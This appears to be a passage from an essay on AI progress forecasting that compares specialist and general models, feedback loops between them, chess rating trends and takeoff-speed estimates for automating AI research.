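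An early 2025 Epoch AI essay used a specialist system to make this kind of forecast. It compared reasoning models with Go programs just before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, when DeepMind used much more computation and made progress that surprised most forecasters. The essay predicted a similar leap in mathematics and gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than any top mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements, given 30 days for each.

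According to the essay, the leap was unlikely to reach every domain. Video editing, for example, relies on judgement that hardly anyone has written down, and checking whether an edit works requires expensive human feedback. The essay therefore predicted that reliable computer-using agents would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models.

Events have so far followed roughly that order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The two percentages are not on a common scale, but the model has much less room to improve on the mathematics test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general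 capability, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

General models can also help produce specialists. AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its problems, and NVIDIA's programming specialist learned from a general model's solutions. A specialist's success is then partly a result of earlier progress in general models, so counting both as evidence counts the same improvement twice. The specialist's success is also weak evidence that a general model will soon have the same ability, but it does suggest that expert-level systems will appear sooner and in more domains, even if no single model combines their abilities.

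Absorption and reverse coupling can reinforce each other. Suppose one unit of improvement in general models leads to a units in specialists, and one unit in specialists leads to b units in general models. An initial gain of 1 in general models becomes

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab), if ab < 1

If a and b are both 0.5, the loop adds a third to the original gain. If ab is 0.9, the loop multiplies the gain by ten, and if ab is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit. Nobody seems to have measured a or b, so forecasters who expect rapid growth from such a loop are guessing their values.

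Companies sometimes end specialist projects for commercial reasons, and these decisions could help show whether general models absorb specialists' work or whether both improve because of a common cause. If general models later fell behind in a cancelled project's domain compared with similar domains, they had probably been absorbing the specialists' work, whereas a common cause would be more likely if they kept pace.

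### Inherited ability and new discovery

Even a short, predictable lag does not imply that progress will speed up, because a general model that copies a specialist learns things someone has already discovered. Suppose specialists in some domain improve steadily and the best general model is eight years behind them. Over the next two years, developers cut the lag to one year. The general model therefore covers nine years of the specialists' progress in two, or 4.5 times their speed. After that, copying can only move it forward at the specialists' pace. A forecaster who extended the trend from those two years would badly overestimate later progress.

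In chess, that pace has been fairly steady. Based on figures in AI Impacts' history, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best rating was 3558. A general model that absorbed the best program of 2020 would gain decades of chess progress at once. To improve further, it would need its own search, its own training games or a better teacher.

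Absorbing old abilities could still help with new discoveries. A model that is good at programming can write and run experiments, including experiments on AI. A model that knows several fields well may find connections between them, as OpenAI's model did between number theory and plane geometry.

Which abilities a general model gains first may therefore matter more than how many it gains. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's forecast, asks whether the skills needed for AI research would be among the first that AI automates or among the last. If they came early, the transition to full automation would be shorter than Davidson's model implied. The review gives arguments for both answers. AI research seems to need deep understanding and creativity, but it also involves a lot of code that computers can sometimes check automatically, has many benchmarks, and requires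 little physical work.

The reviewer also proposed a different way to picture the distance AI has to cover, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a rising tide. On a map of all intellectual work, the area of each region is the size of its market, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The relevant distance is from the lowest point to the highest. A crossing time for chess measures the climb up one hill, and a short lag means that general models can soon follow a specialist up that hill, but neither shows how high the tallest hill is. That height is uncertain. Davidson's report, hosted by the funder Coefficient Giving, gives a best guess of a factor of 10,000 in training computation, with a plausible range from about 10 to 100 million.
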